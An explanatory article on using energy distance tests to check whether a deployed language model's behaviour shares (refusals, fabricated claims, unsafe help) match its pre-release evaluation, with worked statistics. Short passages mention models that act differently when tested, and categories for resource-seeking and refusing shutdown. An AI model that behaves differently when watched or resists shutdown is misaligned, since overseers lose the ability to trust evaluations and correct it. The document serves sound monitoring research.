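# Energy distance tests for whether a deployed AI model behaves as its evaluation predicted

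## What is compared when a deployed model is checked against its evaluation

An energy distance test for behaviour categories is a statistical test of whether an AI model in use shows each kind of behaviour as often as its developer measured before release. The models are large language models, programs that write text in reply to text and can also carry out tasks with software tools. Developers evaluate them by sending them prompts and counting how often they do things such as refuse, invent facts or help with something dangerous. After release, anyone with a sample of the model's responses can make the same counts. The two sets of figures will almost never agree exactly. Energy distance measures the gap by comparing the average distance between points drawn from different distributions with the average distance between points drawn from the same one, and it is zero only when the two distributions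 are equal. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

OpenAI already makes a similar before-and-after comparison, though with statistics other than the energy distance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. A grading model then labels the responses. The team freezes the grader's instructions before release and runs the same grader on real traffic afterwards, so the forecast and realised rates come from the same procedure.

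### From responses to counts

The data are a set of prompts with one response to each. A judge assigns every response a label from a fixed list of behaviour categories. The judge is usually another language model, since thousands of conversations a day are too many for a person to read. For this test, the categories must be mutually exclusive and cover every response, so that each response gets exactly one label and the shares of responses in each category add up to 100%.

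Some evaluations allow a response to fit several categories or none. OpenAI's study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour with a separate grading instruction for each, so one response could count under two headings or none. To turn those 20 yes-or-no rates into a single table of exclusive categories, a developer would need a rule for overlaps, such as counting only the worst label, and a category for everything else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) instead sorts answers into small sets of exclusive categories. Replies to an offer of extra resources are classed as seeking them, declining them or hedging. Replies to the prospect of shutdown or modification are classed as accepting, accepting with conditions or refusing.

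The shares from the evaluation form the reference distribution. Suppose a developer has the reference in the table below, draws 1,000 responses at random in the first week after release, and runs the same judge on them.

| Behaviour category | Reference share | Expected in 1,000 | Observed | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 800 | 770 | −30 | 12.6 |
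| Refusal | 12% | 120 | 130 | +10 | 10.3 |
| Clarifying question | 5% | 50 | 60 | +10 | 6.9 |
| Fabricated claim | 2% | 20 | 25 | +5 | 4.4 |
| Unsafe help | 1% | 10 | 15 | +5 | 3.1 |

Correct answers are down by 30 and every other count is up, with unsafe help up by half. Whether these changes reflect a real difference depends on how much the counts vary by chance. The last column gives the typical size of that variation for each count if the reference shares still hold.

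### Chance, false alarms and missed changes

An agent's scores can vary a lot between runs even when nothing has changed. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of a financial research agent, a language model that reads company filings to answer questions. The agent, the 18 questions and the judge were the same each time. The agent met 105 of 149 criteria in its worst run and 123 in its best, a difference of about 12 percentage points. Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria switched between met and unmet.

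The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so deployed responses fall into the five categories with exactly the reference probabilities. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as far from the reference as the observed one. People often misread it as the probability that the model is unchanged. Suppose 15 of 1,000 randomly sampled responses give unsafe help. If the true rate is still 1%, a sample of that size will contain 15 or more unsafe responses about 8% of the time, so the p-value, counting only increases, is 0.08.

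The developer turns a p-value into an alarm by choosing a cut-off in advance, commonly 0.05. The cut-off limits the false-alarm rate, which is how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. For unsafe help, an alarm set at 16 or more responses has a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Power is the probability of an alarm when something has changed, and it depends on the size of the change. The 16-or-more rule detects a rise from 1% to 2% about 85% of the time, but a rise from 1% to 1.5% only 43% of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore decent evidence against a doubling of unsafe help but weak evidence against a rise by half. As a rule of thumb, Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, suggests calculating the power against the smallest change that would matter in practice and, if it is below 80%, drawing no conclusion from the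 absence of an alarm.

The developer could write a rule like this for each category, but each added rule raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent checks at 5% each would raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The five counts are not independent, since they have to sum to 1,000, but the problem is much the same. It also arises if the developer looks at the results first and then singles out correct answers because their count is furthest from expectation, at 2.4 standard deviations below. The energy test avoids the problem by reducing the whole table to one number with one p-value.

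A one-sample test treats the reference shares as exactly known and allows for chance only in the deployment sample, while a two-sample test allows for chance in both the evaluation and the deployment sample. Because the evaluation is itself a sample, the one-sample test is an approximation, and it is a good one only when the evaluation is much larger than the deployment sample.

Ba shows how large the error can be for the Population Stability Index, a common measure of how far category shares have moved. With five categories and two samples of equal size, the one-sample formula gives false alarms 31.5% of the time instead of 5%. Ba's worked example compares a weekly sample of 3,000 with a reference built from 20,000 prompts, and treats that reference as exact. By the same arithmetic, the false-alarm rate there would be about 8%. With 1,000 responses a week and the same reference, it would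 be 6%.

### Four reasons the shares can differ

If the alarm goes off and chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift in the shares, the first explanation to consider is a change in the model. Providers update models under unchanged names, as Kaplan points out, and businesses fine-tune them, or train them further for a special task. A provider can also alter a hosted model's behaviour without retraining it. The conference abstract of *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring hosted models, lists quantization (storing the model's parameters at lower precision), caching, routing and hardware among the possible causes. These may not affect uptime or response times.

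The prompts may also have changed. Suppose the model refuses 30% of medical questions and 10% of everything else. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, it refuses 12% overall, as in the reference. If they rise to 15% of traffic, it refuses 13%, which accounts for all ten of the extra refusals in the table without any change in the model. A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* covers 192 real cases in which prompts differed over time, between groups of users or between regions, and finds that even moderate shifts were associated with large drops in performance, averaging 73%. The researchers trained the 81 models they studied themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large commercial model.

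A model may also act differently when tested. In that case, nothing changed at release, and the reference was a poor forecast from the start. Kaplan regards this as a limit on every behavioural measurement, however good the judge is and whether the difference is strategic or a side effect of training. OpenAI regenerates responses inside real conversations partly to avoid giving the model cues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues trace many of their largest forecast errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which can affect a model's behaviour even if it doesn't notice that it is being tested.

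The last possibility is that the measurement changed. A new judge that mislabels one correct answer in eighty as a clarifying question would by itself produce the ten extra clarifying questions in the table. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) describe a real case of measurement affecting results in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They repeatedly asked a small Google model to classify a borrower by rules given in the prompt, where the right answer was "medium risk". With one wording, some responses opened with "high risk" before correcting themselves. Those responses are errors if the analyst counts the first classification, but the model was right every time if the whole response counts.

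An imperfect judge can avoid this trouble if its errors are the same before and after. An unchanged model will then still look unchanged, as long as the prompts are similar. Kaplan argues that such errors cancel except when a change falls entirely in the judge's blind spot. That is a little generous, because they can also make other real changes look smaller than they are.

A test on totals uses only five counts and five percentages, so it cannot tell these causes apart. Ten extra refusals look the same whether the provider made the model more cautious or more people asked about their medication. Totals can also hide a change completely. For example, an update could make the model refuse 40 harmless requests it used to answer and answer 40 dangerous ones it used to refuse. If the categories record only answers and refusals, the shares and the energy statistic stay the same. *RADE* (2026),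 a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a statistic that would detect this change: the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating, for the same request. If those 80 requests came out of 1,000, the statistic would be 8%. Calculating it requires both versions to handle the same requests, but in live traffic each request normally goes to only one.

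### Proposals for monitoring distributions

Some of the clearest calls for such checks come from medicine and finance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want monitoring to use hypothesis tests with stated error rates. They would first test whether the data have the same distribution before and after deployment, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set by the user. Their tests are two-sample, and they consider only predictive models such as diagnostic classifiers. They leave out language models because, they argue, monitoring is unsolved even in the simpler case.

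Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, do address language models. Their October 2026 framework runs the same prompt many times, maps the responses to a short list of outcomes and stores the share of responses in each outcome as a behavioural reference. It then measures how far later runs are from that reference or from the previous period. The reference can also be an externally specified distribution. This is very close to the comparison in the table above, but the monitoring step has no rule for how large a distance must be to count as a deviation.

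The experiments use 50 runs per condition and, as a descriptive tolerance, count a change when an outcome's share moves by more than six percentage points, which is three responses. If an outcome's true share is 90%, two batches of 50 from an unchanged model will differ by more than that roughly a quarter of the time, which is acceptable for describing results but too often for an alarm.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the Santander AI Lab, compares the observed distribution of agents' decisions with an expected one and sets an alarm threshold. It also gives a reason to monitor every category, not only the forbidden one. In its simulation, agents choose among eight actions, one of them prohibited, and behaviour drifts first among the seven harmless ones. With false alarms held to 5% or less, monitoring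 the whole distribution gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for monitoring the prohibited action alone. The researchers designed the drift to happen in that order, so the result shows only that early warning is possible. They also concede that such a monitor may miss harms that leave the chosen totals unchanged.

The Population Stability Index is the standard measure for categories in commercial monitoring tools, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend. Users conventionally read an index below 0.10 as little change. Ba objects that this cut-off ignores sample size, and the table above, with an index of 0.007, supports the objection. Ba's calibrated rule for five categories sets the 5% alarm line at about 0.0095 for 1,000 responses and about 0.00095 for 10,000. The shares in the table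 would therefore clearly set off an alarm in a sample of 10,000 but not in one of 1,000, while the conventional reading is "little change" for both.

Repeated searches, the latest in December 2026, found no published use of the one-sample energy test on AI behaviour categories, though closely related methods exist. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* applies energy distance to hosted models, but it compares two samples of text, converted into lists of numbers, and gets its p-values by reshuffling the pooled data many times. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) does much the same with an agent's next action. It samples 16 actions before and 16 after an edit to the agent's earlier reasoning, then reshuffles the 32 actions 2,000 times.

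Ba comes closest, because one of the paper's five measures is the sum of squared differences between shares, which is what energy distance becomes when any two different categories count as equally far apart. But Ba does not call it energy distance, and the paper's language-model example is a simulation that sorts users' prompts to a bank and does not measure the model's behaviour. Ba also prefers other measures in general and would keep this one for shifts concentrated in a few categories, because its p-value takes more work to compute.

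## The energy statistic for a table of categories

The energy distance between two distributions depends on three averages. Let X and X′ be two labels drawn at random from the deployed responses, Y and Y′ two labels drawn at random from the reference distribution, and d a distance between labels. The energy distance is

2E d(X,Y) − E d(X,X′) − E d(Y,Y′),

where E stands for the average over all such draws. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. (Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, keep the name for the square root of this expression, but many papers drop the root, and the version without it leads to the test for categories.)

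The simplest distance between labels is the discrete distance, which is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The average distance is then the probability that two labels differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, two labels from the reference differ with probability 0.34260, two from deployment with probability 0.38575, and one from each with probability 0.36475. The energy distance is twice the last probability minus the other two, which is 0.00115.

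Equal distributions have an energy distance of zero. Whether unequal distributions can also have an energy distance of zero depends on the choice of d. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) states the condition that keeps the energy distance from being negative. Suppose each category has a weight, positive or negative, and the weights add up to zero. The distance between each pair of categories is multiplied by their two weights, and the results are added up. If the total is never positive, whatever the weights, the distance has "negative type". The differences between two sets of shares are weights of this kind, since both sets add up to one, and the energy distance is minus the total. If the total is also zero only when every weight is zero, the distance has "strong negative type", and an energy distance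 of zero means that the distributions are equal. Strong negative type is usually defined in terms of distributions in general, but *Distance covariance in metric spaces* (Lyons, 2013) notes that the two definitions are equivalent for a finite set of points. The discrete distance has strong negative type.

### Gravity, electric charge and kernels

Gábor Székely introduced energy statistics in lectures in Budapest and at MIT, Yale and Columbia in 1984 and 1985. The name comes from Newton's gravitational potential energy. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, compare observations to heavenly bodies with a potential energy that is zero only if the null hypothesis is true. For numbers on a line, the energy distance is exactly twice a distance that Harald Cramér proposed in 1928. In two or more dimensions the two differ, because only Cramér's distance changes when the axes are rotated.

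In *A new class of binning-free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests*, the physicists Aslan and Zech (2002) develop a similar test by treating the observed data and the expected distribution as electric charges of opposite sign. The energy is lowest when the charges cancel out everywhere. To test whether a simulation described 20 particle tracks from an experiment at the German laboratory DESY, they calculated the energy of the tracks relative to the simulation, then did the same for 100 simulated samples of 20 tracks. The real tracks had a higher energy than all 100 samples, so the simulation did not describe them well.

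In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, a review of more than 100 such methods, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) credit the physicists with proposing the energy statistic first, in 2003, followed by Székely and Rizzo in 2004. They may be right about the first published two-sample test, but Székely's lectures came almost two decades earlier.

In machine learning, the same measure is called maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two points are, and its square is E k(X,X′) + E k(Y,Y′) − 2E k(X,Y). Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that every energy distance based on a distance of negative type corresponds to a maximum mean discrepancy for some kernel, and vice versa. For categories, the kernel that matches the discrete distance is 1 for identical labels and 0 for different ones. This kernel is one minus the distance, so substituting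 it into the formula gives exactly the energy distance.

For categories too, the maximum mean discrepancy is the largest possible difference between the mean score in deployment and the mean score in the reference. An analyst can give each category any score, as long as the squares of the scores add up to at most one. In the example, the scores that give the largest difference are about −0.88 for correct answers, 0.29 each for refusals and clarifying questions, and 0.15 each for fabricated claims and unsafe help. The means then differ by 0.034, and the square of this difference is 0.00115.

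### From average distances to squared differences

Number the categories from 1 to k. Let pᵢ be the reference share of category i, p̂ᵢ its observed share, and D the table of distances, with dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. A deployed response has label i and an independent draw from the reference has label j with probability p̂ᵢpⱼ. The average distance between the two is therefore the sum of p̂ᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of categories, or p̂ᵀDp in matrix notation. In the same way, the average distance within the deployed sample is p̂ᵀDp̂ and the average within the reference is pᵀDp. Putting the three together gives

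2p̂ᵀDp − p̂ᵀDp̂ − pᵀDp = −(p̂ − p)ᵀD(p̂ − p).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, as long as the distance from i to j is the same as from j to i. The energy statistic is this quantity times the number of responses, n:

−n(p̂ − p)ᵀD(p̂ − p).

With the discrete distance, D has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, so it is a table of all ones minus the identity matrix. The table of ones contributes the square of the sum of the differences p̂ᵢ − pᵢ. That sum is zero, because both sets of shares add up to one. Only the identity matrix is left, and the two minus signs cancel:

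n Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)².

This equals the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, divided by n. The sum also shows why the discrete distance has strong negative type, since a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. *Tests for categorical data beyond Pearson* (Castro-Prado, González-Manteiga and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by working out the three averages separately.

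In the example, the squared differences in counts are 900, 100, 100, 25 and 25. They add up to 1,150, and dividing by 1,000 gives an energy statistic of 1.15.

The factor n keeps chance variation on the same scale at every sample size. Rizzo and Székely note that when nothing has changed, the statistic averages exactly the mean distance between two draws from the reference, which here is 0.34 for either 1,000 or 10,000 responses. If the true shares after release were those in the table, the statistic would average about 1.5 with 1,000 responses and 11.9 with 10,000. Any fixed difference, however small, therefore becomes detectable with a large enough sample.

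The average distance within the deployed sample includes each response paired with itself, at distance zero. Without those pairs, the statistic in the example would be 0.76 instead of 1.15, and its average would be zero when nothing has changed. But it could then be negative, and Székely and Rizzo keep the self-pairs partly because a quantity that is never negative is easier to interpret as a distance.

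### Pearson's sum without the denominators

The standard test for a table like this is the chi-squared test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900. It uses the same squared differences but divides each by the expected count before adding them up. The results are very different:

| Behaviour category | Squared difference in counts | Contribution to energy statistic | Contribution to Pearson's statistic |
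|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 900 | 0.900 | 1.125 |
| Refusal | 100 | 0.100 | 0.833 |
| Clarifying question | 100 | 0.100 | 2.000 |
| Fabricated claim | 25 | 0.025 | 1.250 |
| Unsafe help | 25 | 0.025 | 2.500 |
| Total | 1,150 | 1.150 | 7.708 |

The totals are on different scales, so Pearson's 7.71 is not stronger evidence than the energy statistic's 1.15 just because it is larger. When nothing has changed, Pearson's statistic averages 4, one less than the number of categories, and the energy statistic averages 0.34. More importantly, the categories contribute to the two totals in different proportions. Correct answers account for 78% of the energy statistic but only 15% of Pearson's, while unsafe help accounts for 2% and 32%, respectively.

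This matters for safety monitoring because the worst behaviours are usually the rarest. Suppose unsafe help doubled from 10 responses to 20, correct answers fell from 800 to 790, and nothing else changed. The energy statistic would be 0.2, which is less than its average when the model hasn't changed. Pearson's statistic would be 10.1. *Computing the confidence levels for a root-mean-square test of goodness-of-fit* (Perkins, Tygert and Ward, 2010) acknowledges this weakness of the undivided sum and recommends also running a test of Pearson's type when relative changes in rare categories matter.

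Pearson's division also gives the statistic the same null distribution in large samples, whatever the reference shares are, so one printed table of critical values works for every reference. The null distribution of the undivided sum depends on the reference shares, so each new reference needs its own calculation. Perkins and colleagues argue that computers have made this convenience unnecessary. They also object that dividing by very small probabilities can weaken the test unless the analyst first merges rare categories, which is a problem if one of them is "unsafe help".

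The energy test and Pearson's test give the same p-value in two situations, provided each uses its correct null distribution. The first is when there are only two categories, because any rise in one is an equal fall in the other. If the reference share of one category is p, the energy statistic is always 2p(1 − p) times Pearson's. For example, when the categories are unsafe help and everything else, the energy statistic is 0.05 and Pearson's is 2.525, and the ratio is 0.0198 whatever the data. The second is when there are k equally likely categories, because every denominator in Pearson's statistic is then the same and it equals k times the energy statistic. In both situations the statistics differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect which results are more extreme than others. With three or more categories and unequal reference shares, the tests can disagree.

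### Who had the test first

Perkins and colleagues used the statistic n Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)², where n is the sample size and p̂ᵢ and pᵢ are the observed and expected shares of category i, before Castro-Prado and colleagues derived it from energy statistics in the *Biometrical Journal* in 2026. Perkins and colleagues present it as the square of a "root-mean-square" statistic and work out its distribution in large samples. Castro-Prado and colleagues do not cite this work. They say they know of no earlier test of fit to a discrete distribution based on energy statistics, which may well be correct as a claim about the energy derivation.

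Perkins and colleagues also credit earlier discussions for the idea, including lecture notes from 1974. Aslan and Zech had already come close to it in their work on energy tests. They show that their energy test, with a weight that is constant inside a fixed bin and zero outside it, is equivalent to the chi-squared test when the expected distribution is uniform. That weight is the kernel that matches the discrete distance, with bins as the categories. They also note that in the extreme case where only coinciding points interact, their energy becomes an integral of squared differences. They set this case aside because they were working with continuous measurements, which, unlike labels, hardly ever coincide exactly.

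A developer can therefore draw on two separate literatures when using the test. Unlike the root-mean-square version, the energy derivation can account for some categories being more alike than others.

### Choosing how far apart two behaviours are

If a share δ of responses moves from category i to category j and nothing else changes, the matrix formula gives a statistic of 2nδ²dᵢⱼ. The test therefore weights a move between two categories by the distance between them. Under the discrete distance, a shift from correct answers to clarifying questions counts as much as an equal shift from correct answers to unsafe help.

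The p-value depends only on the ratios between distances. For example, doubling every distance doubles both the statistic and its chance variation, so the p-value stays the same.

By the same algebra as before, Pearson's statistic is also an energy statistic, in which the distance between two different categories is the average of 1/pᵢ and 1/pⱼ. In the example, correct answers and refusals are 4.8 apart, while fabricated claims and unsafe help are 75 apart. (Aslan and Zech propose a similar adjustment for continuous data, dividing by the expected density to keep their test close to the chi-squared test.) Pearson's distances depend only on how rare the categories are, so a harmless quirk that appears in 1% of responses gets the same weight as unsafe help at 1%.

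A developer can also set the distances between categories by hand. Suppose the developer considers refusals and clarifying questions similar enough to place them half as far apart as other pairs. The statistic in the example then rises from 1.15 to 1.25, because both categories grew and the smaller distance makes the test treat their growth partly as one larger change. At a distance of zero, the two categories merge and the statistic is 1.35. If one had grown while the other shrank, reducing the distance between them would have lowered the statistic.

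For categories with a natural order, such as severity grades, the obvious distance is the number of steps between them, |i − j|. This distance counts the boundaries that lie between two categories. Each boundary splits the scale into a lower and an upper part, and with two parts the energy statistic is 2n times the squared difference in the share of the lower part. Adding up over the boundaries gives

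2n Σ(F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ)²,

where F̂ᵢ and Fᵢ are the observed and expected shares of responses in category i or below. This is the discrete version of Cramér's distance. The better-known Cramér–von Mises test is a close relative that weights each squared difference by the reference distribution. Székely and Rizzo explain that its inventors added the weights so that the critical values would no longer depend on the reference, which is the same convenience that Pearson's denominators provide.

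The steps between categories don't have to be equal. Suppose a developer gives safe responses a severity of 0, borderline ones 1 and harmful ones 5, and uses the difference in severity as the distance. Each boundary then gets a weight equal to the gap across it, 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The statistic is five times as large when one percentage point of responses moves from safe to harmful as when it moves from safe to borderline.

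The larger distances also amplify chance variation. The table below shows by how much for 1,000 responses when the reference is 95% safe, 4% borderline and 1% harmful. Each alarm line is the value that the statistic exceeds 5% of the time when nothing has changed, according to its large-sample distribution.

| | Discrete distance | Severity 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average when nothing has changed | 0.10 | 0.17 |
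| 5% alarm line | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Ten responses move from safe to borderline | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten responses move from safe to harmful | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When harmful responses double from 10 to 20, the statistic stays below the alarm line with the discrete distance but is well above it with the severity scale. The severity scale makes the statistic about five times larger, but it also raises the alarm line, so the net gain is a factor of about three. The test becomes less sensitive, however, to a move from safe to borderline, for which the statistic drops from 60% of the alarm line to 36%. A very high score for harmful responses would in effect make the test a check on the harmful rate alone. Pearson's test would also detect the doubling here, with a statistic of 10.1 against an alarm line of 5.99, but only because harmful responses are rare in this reference.

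The numbers 0, 1 and 5 are a judgement about how bad each outcome is. Stolte and colleagues list the freedom to build in such knowledge as an advantage of distance-based methods. That freedom also lets a developer try several scales and report the one with the most convenient result, so the scale and the p-value cut-off both need to be fixed before anyone sees the deployment data.

Some natural-looking distances, such as squared differences in severity, fail the condition of strong negative type, and the test can then miss a change completely. Rizzo and Székely point out that with squared distances, the energy distance is zero whenever the two averages are equal. Suppose that 25 of the 40 borderline responses are replaced by 20 safe responses and 5 harmful ones. Average severity does not change, so the squared version gives zero, although harmful responses are up by half. With plain differences,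 the statistic is 1.0.

Counting mismatched attributes can fail in a similar way. Suppose a judge marks each response as accurate or inaccurate and as polite or rude, and the distance between two responses is the number of marks on which they differ. In the evaluation, half the responses are accurate and polite and half are inaccurate and rude. After release, half are accurate and rude and half are inaccurate and polite. No response after release falls into a category from the evaluation, but all three average distances are 1, so the energy distance is zero. This distance is an instance of what Rizzo and Székely call the taxicab metric, which has negative type but not strong negative type. Lyons shows that taking the square root of every distance fixes the problem, and in this example it raises the energy distance to 0.59.

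Distances set by hand can even make the energy distance negative. Suppose five categories are divided into a group of two and a group of three, with a distance of 2 between categories in the same group and 1 between categories in different groups. These distances satisfy the usual rules, including that no detour is shorter than the direct route. Yet if the reference responses are split evenly over the group of two and the deployed responses evenly over the group of three, the energy distance is 2 − 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. A developer can avoid all of these problems by placing the categories as distinct points on a line or in ordinary space and using the straight-line distances between them.

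## Computing the p-value without resampling

The energy statistic in the five-category example is 1.15, compared with an average of 0.34 when the model hasn't changed. Whether 1.15 justifies an alarm depends on how often an unchanged model would reach it by chance in a sample of 1,000 responses. That frequency depends on the reference distribution. With the example's reference distribution, an unchanged model exceeds 1.04 in 5% of samples. With five equally likely categories, the 5% threshold is 1.90. If 99% of responses were correct and the other four categories split the rest equally, the threshold would be about 0.06.

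The lines differ because some shares vary more than others. The variance of an observed share is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when a category has half of the responses and close to zero when it has nearly all or nearly none. An alarm line computed for one reference can therefore be badly wrong for another. With the line at 1.04, a test with five equally likely categories would give false alarms 27% of the time. With the line at 1.90, the test in the example would give false alarms 0.6% of the time but would miss many real changes.

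### Permutation, bootstrap and Monte Carlo

Most energy tests find the null distribution by brute force. In a two-sample test, the usual method is permutation. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the labels that mark which sample each observation came from, and recalculates the energy distance. If the samples come from the same distribution, every assignment of the labels is equally likely, so the shuffled values show how much the distance varies by chance. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) gives the standard formula for the p-value after b shuffles:

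(1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one) / (b + 1).

The added ones count the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero. *PTED* (2026), a two-sample test of this kind for scientific data, has a false-alarm rate that never exceeds the stated level, for any distribution and sample size. *Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration* (2026), which uses energy distance to study the shape of data, gives the usual reason for shuffling: the null distribution is generally unknown.

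A one-sample test has no second sample to shuffle with, but the developer can simulate from the known reference. This means drawing 1,000 labels at random with the reference probabilities, calculating the statistic, and repeating this thousands of times, which is called a Monte Carlo test. A parametric bootstrap usually fits a distribution to the data and then simulates from it, but when the reference is fully known there is nothing to fit, so the two methods are the same. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the deployed responses, would need a correction because its samples would centre on the deployed shares, and the test needs samples centred on the reference to estimate the null distribution.

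Simulation adds noise to the p-value. If the true p-value is 0.038, an estimate from 999 simulated samples has a standard error of 0.006, and about one run in 40 would produce an estimate above 0.05. With 10,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.002. Smaller p-values need more samples to reach the same relative precision. Estimating a p-value of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about 100,000.

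### The limit theorem

For a table of categories with a known reference, the developer can calculate the null distribution directly, at least in large samples. Castro-Prado and colleagues prove that when nothing has changed and n grows,

n Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² → λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + … + λₖ₋₁Zₖ₋₁².

The Zs are independent standard normal variables, so each Z² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights λ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else.

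The shortest proof starts by writing each response as a list of k numbers, with a 1 for its category and 0 for the others, so that p̂ is the average of these lists. When nothing has changed, the entry for category i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The entries for two different categories i and j have covariance −pᵢpⱼ, because a response cannot be in both. C is therefore the covariance matrix of a single response. The energy statistic is the squared length of the vector √n(p̂ − p), which by the central limit theorem approaches a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance matrix C.

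Rotating a vector does not change its length, so the squared length of the Gaussian vector is the sum of its squared components along the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular. These components are independent, and their variances are the eigenvalues of C. The square of a Gaussian with variance λ is λ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, and adding these squares gives the formula. One eigenvalue is always zero because the differences p̂ᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero, which leaves k − 1 terms.

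Castro-Prado and colleagues give a longer argument using the theory of averages over pairs of observations. Their proof has slips in the coefficients of the term for responses paired with themselves, but the corrected term tends to the sum of the eigenvalues, as the theorem requires. Perkins and colleagues derive the same distribution using a matrix built from 1/pᵢ, whose nonzero eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the λs.

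The same argument explains why Pearson's test needs only one table of critical values. Dividing each squared difference by pᵢ turns all k − 1 eigenvalues into ones. The weighted sum then becomes an ordinary chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose distribution doesn't depend on the reference shares.

If the developer treats the reference as exact, nothing in C is estimated from the deployment data. Castro-Prado and colleagues note this as a practical difference from their test of independence between two variables, where they must use estimated shares in the matrices. A reference with a parameter fitted to the deployment data would need a different calculation. For one fitted parameter, Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2010) find in part II of their paper on the root-mean-square test that the sum has k − 2 terms, with new weights.

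The theorem also extends to distances set by hand. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (Ahmed, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the general result that a quadratic expression in Gaussian variables with mean zero is a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables. The weights are the eigenvalues of the product of the covariance matrix and the matrix of the expression. For the energy statistic with a distance table D, that product is −CD. In the earlier example with severities 0, 1 and 5, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.126 and 0.048, which add up to the average of 0.17 and produce the alarm line of 0.55.

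### The running example

To compute the p-value, we form C from the reference shares, find its eigenvalues, and calculate the probability that the weighted sum exceeds the observed statistic.

In the example, the diagonal of C is 0.16, 0.1056, 0.0475, 0.0196 and 0.0099. The entry for correct answers and refusals is −0.8 × 0.12 = −0.096, and the other entries follow in the same way. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.2376, 0.0678, 0.0254 and 0.0117. When all the reference shares are different, as they are here, a calculator is enough to check an eigenvalue, because each one solves

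Σ pᵢ/(pᵢ − λ) = 0.

The eigenvalues must also add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 1 − Σpᵢ² = 0.3426. This is the average distance between two draws from the reference, so the limit has the same average as the statistic.

The weighted sum exceeds 1.15 with probability 0.038. The example is 2.06 standard deviations from the reference in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and this contributes 1.00 of the 1.15. In that direction, correct answers fall while the other categories, mainly refusals, rise.

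Pearson's statistic for the same table is 7.71. With four degrees of freedom its p-value is 0.10, so with a cut-off of 0.05 the energy test would raise an alarm and Pearson's test would not. The result is the other way round for the doubling of unsafe help described earlier, in which ten correct answers become unsafe ones:

| Change in 1,000 responses | Energy statistic | p-value | Pearson's statistic | p-value |
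|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers down 30, every other category up | 1.15 | 0.038 | 7.71 | 0.10 |
| Ten responses move from correct to unsafe | 0.20 | 0.55 | 10.1 | 0.038 |

### Evaluating the tail

With unequal weights, the probability that the sum exceeds a given value has no simple formula, but several numerical methods can calculate it.

Castro-Prado and colleagues use R. W. Farebrother's 1984 algorithm. It calculates a series, due to Ruben, that expresses the weighted sum as a mixture of chi-squared distributions with increasing degrees of freedom. The proportions in the mixture add up to one, so the program can calculate how much it has left out when it stops. The series requires every weight to be positive, which is always true for this test. It needs more terms when the eigenvalues are far apart, as they are when some behaviours are very rare. Ahmed and colleagues mention that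 the program can compute the coefficients once and reuse them for every new value of the statistic, which is useful for monitoring. Methods based on integration have to start again each time.

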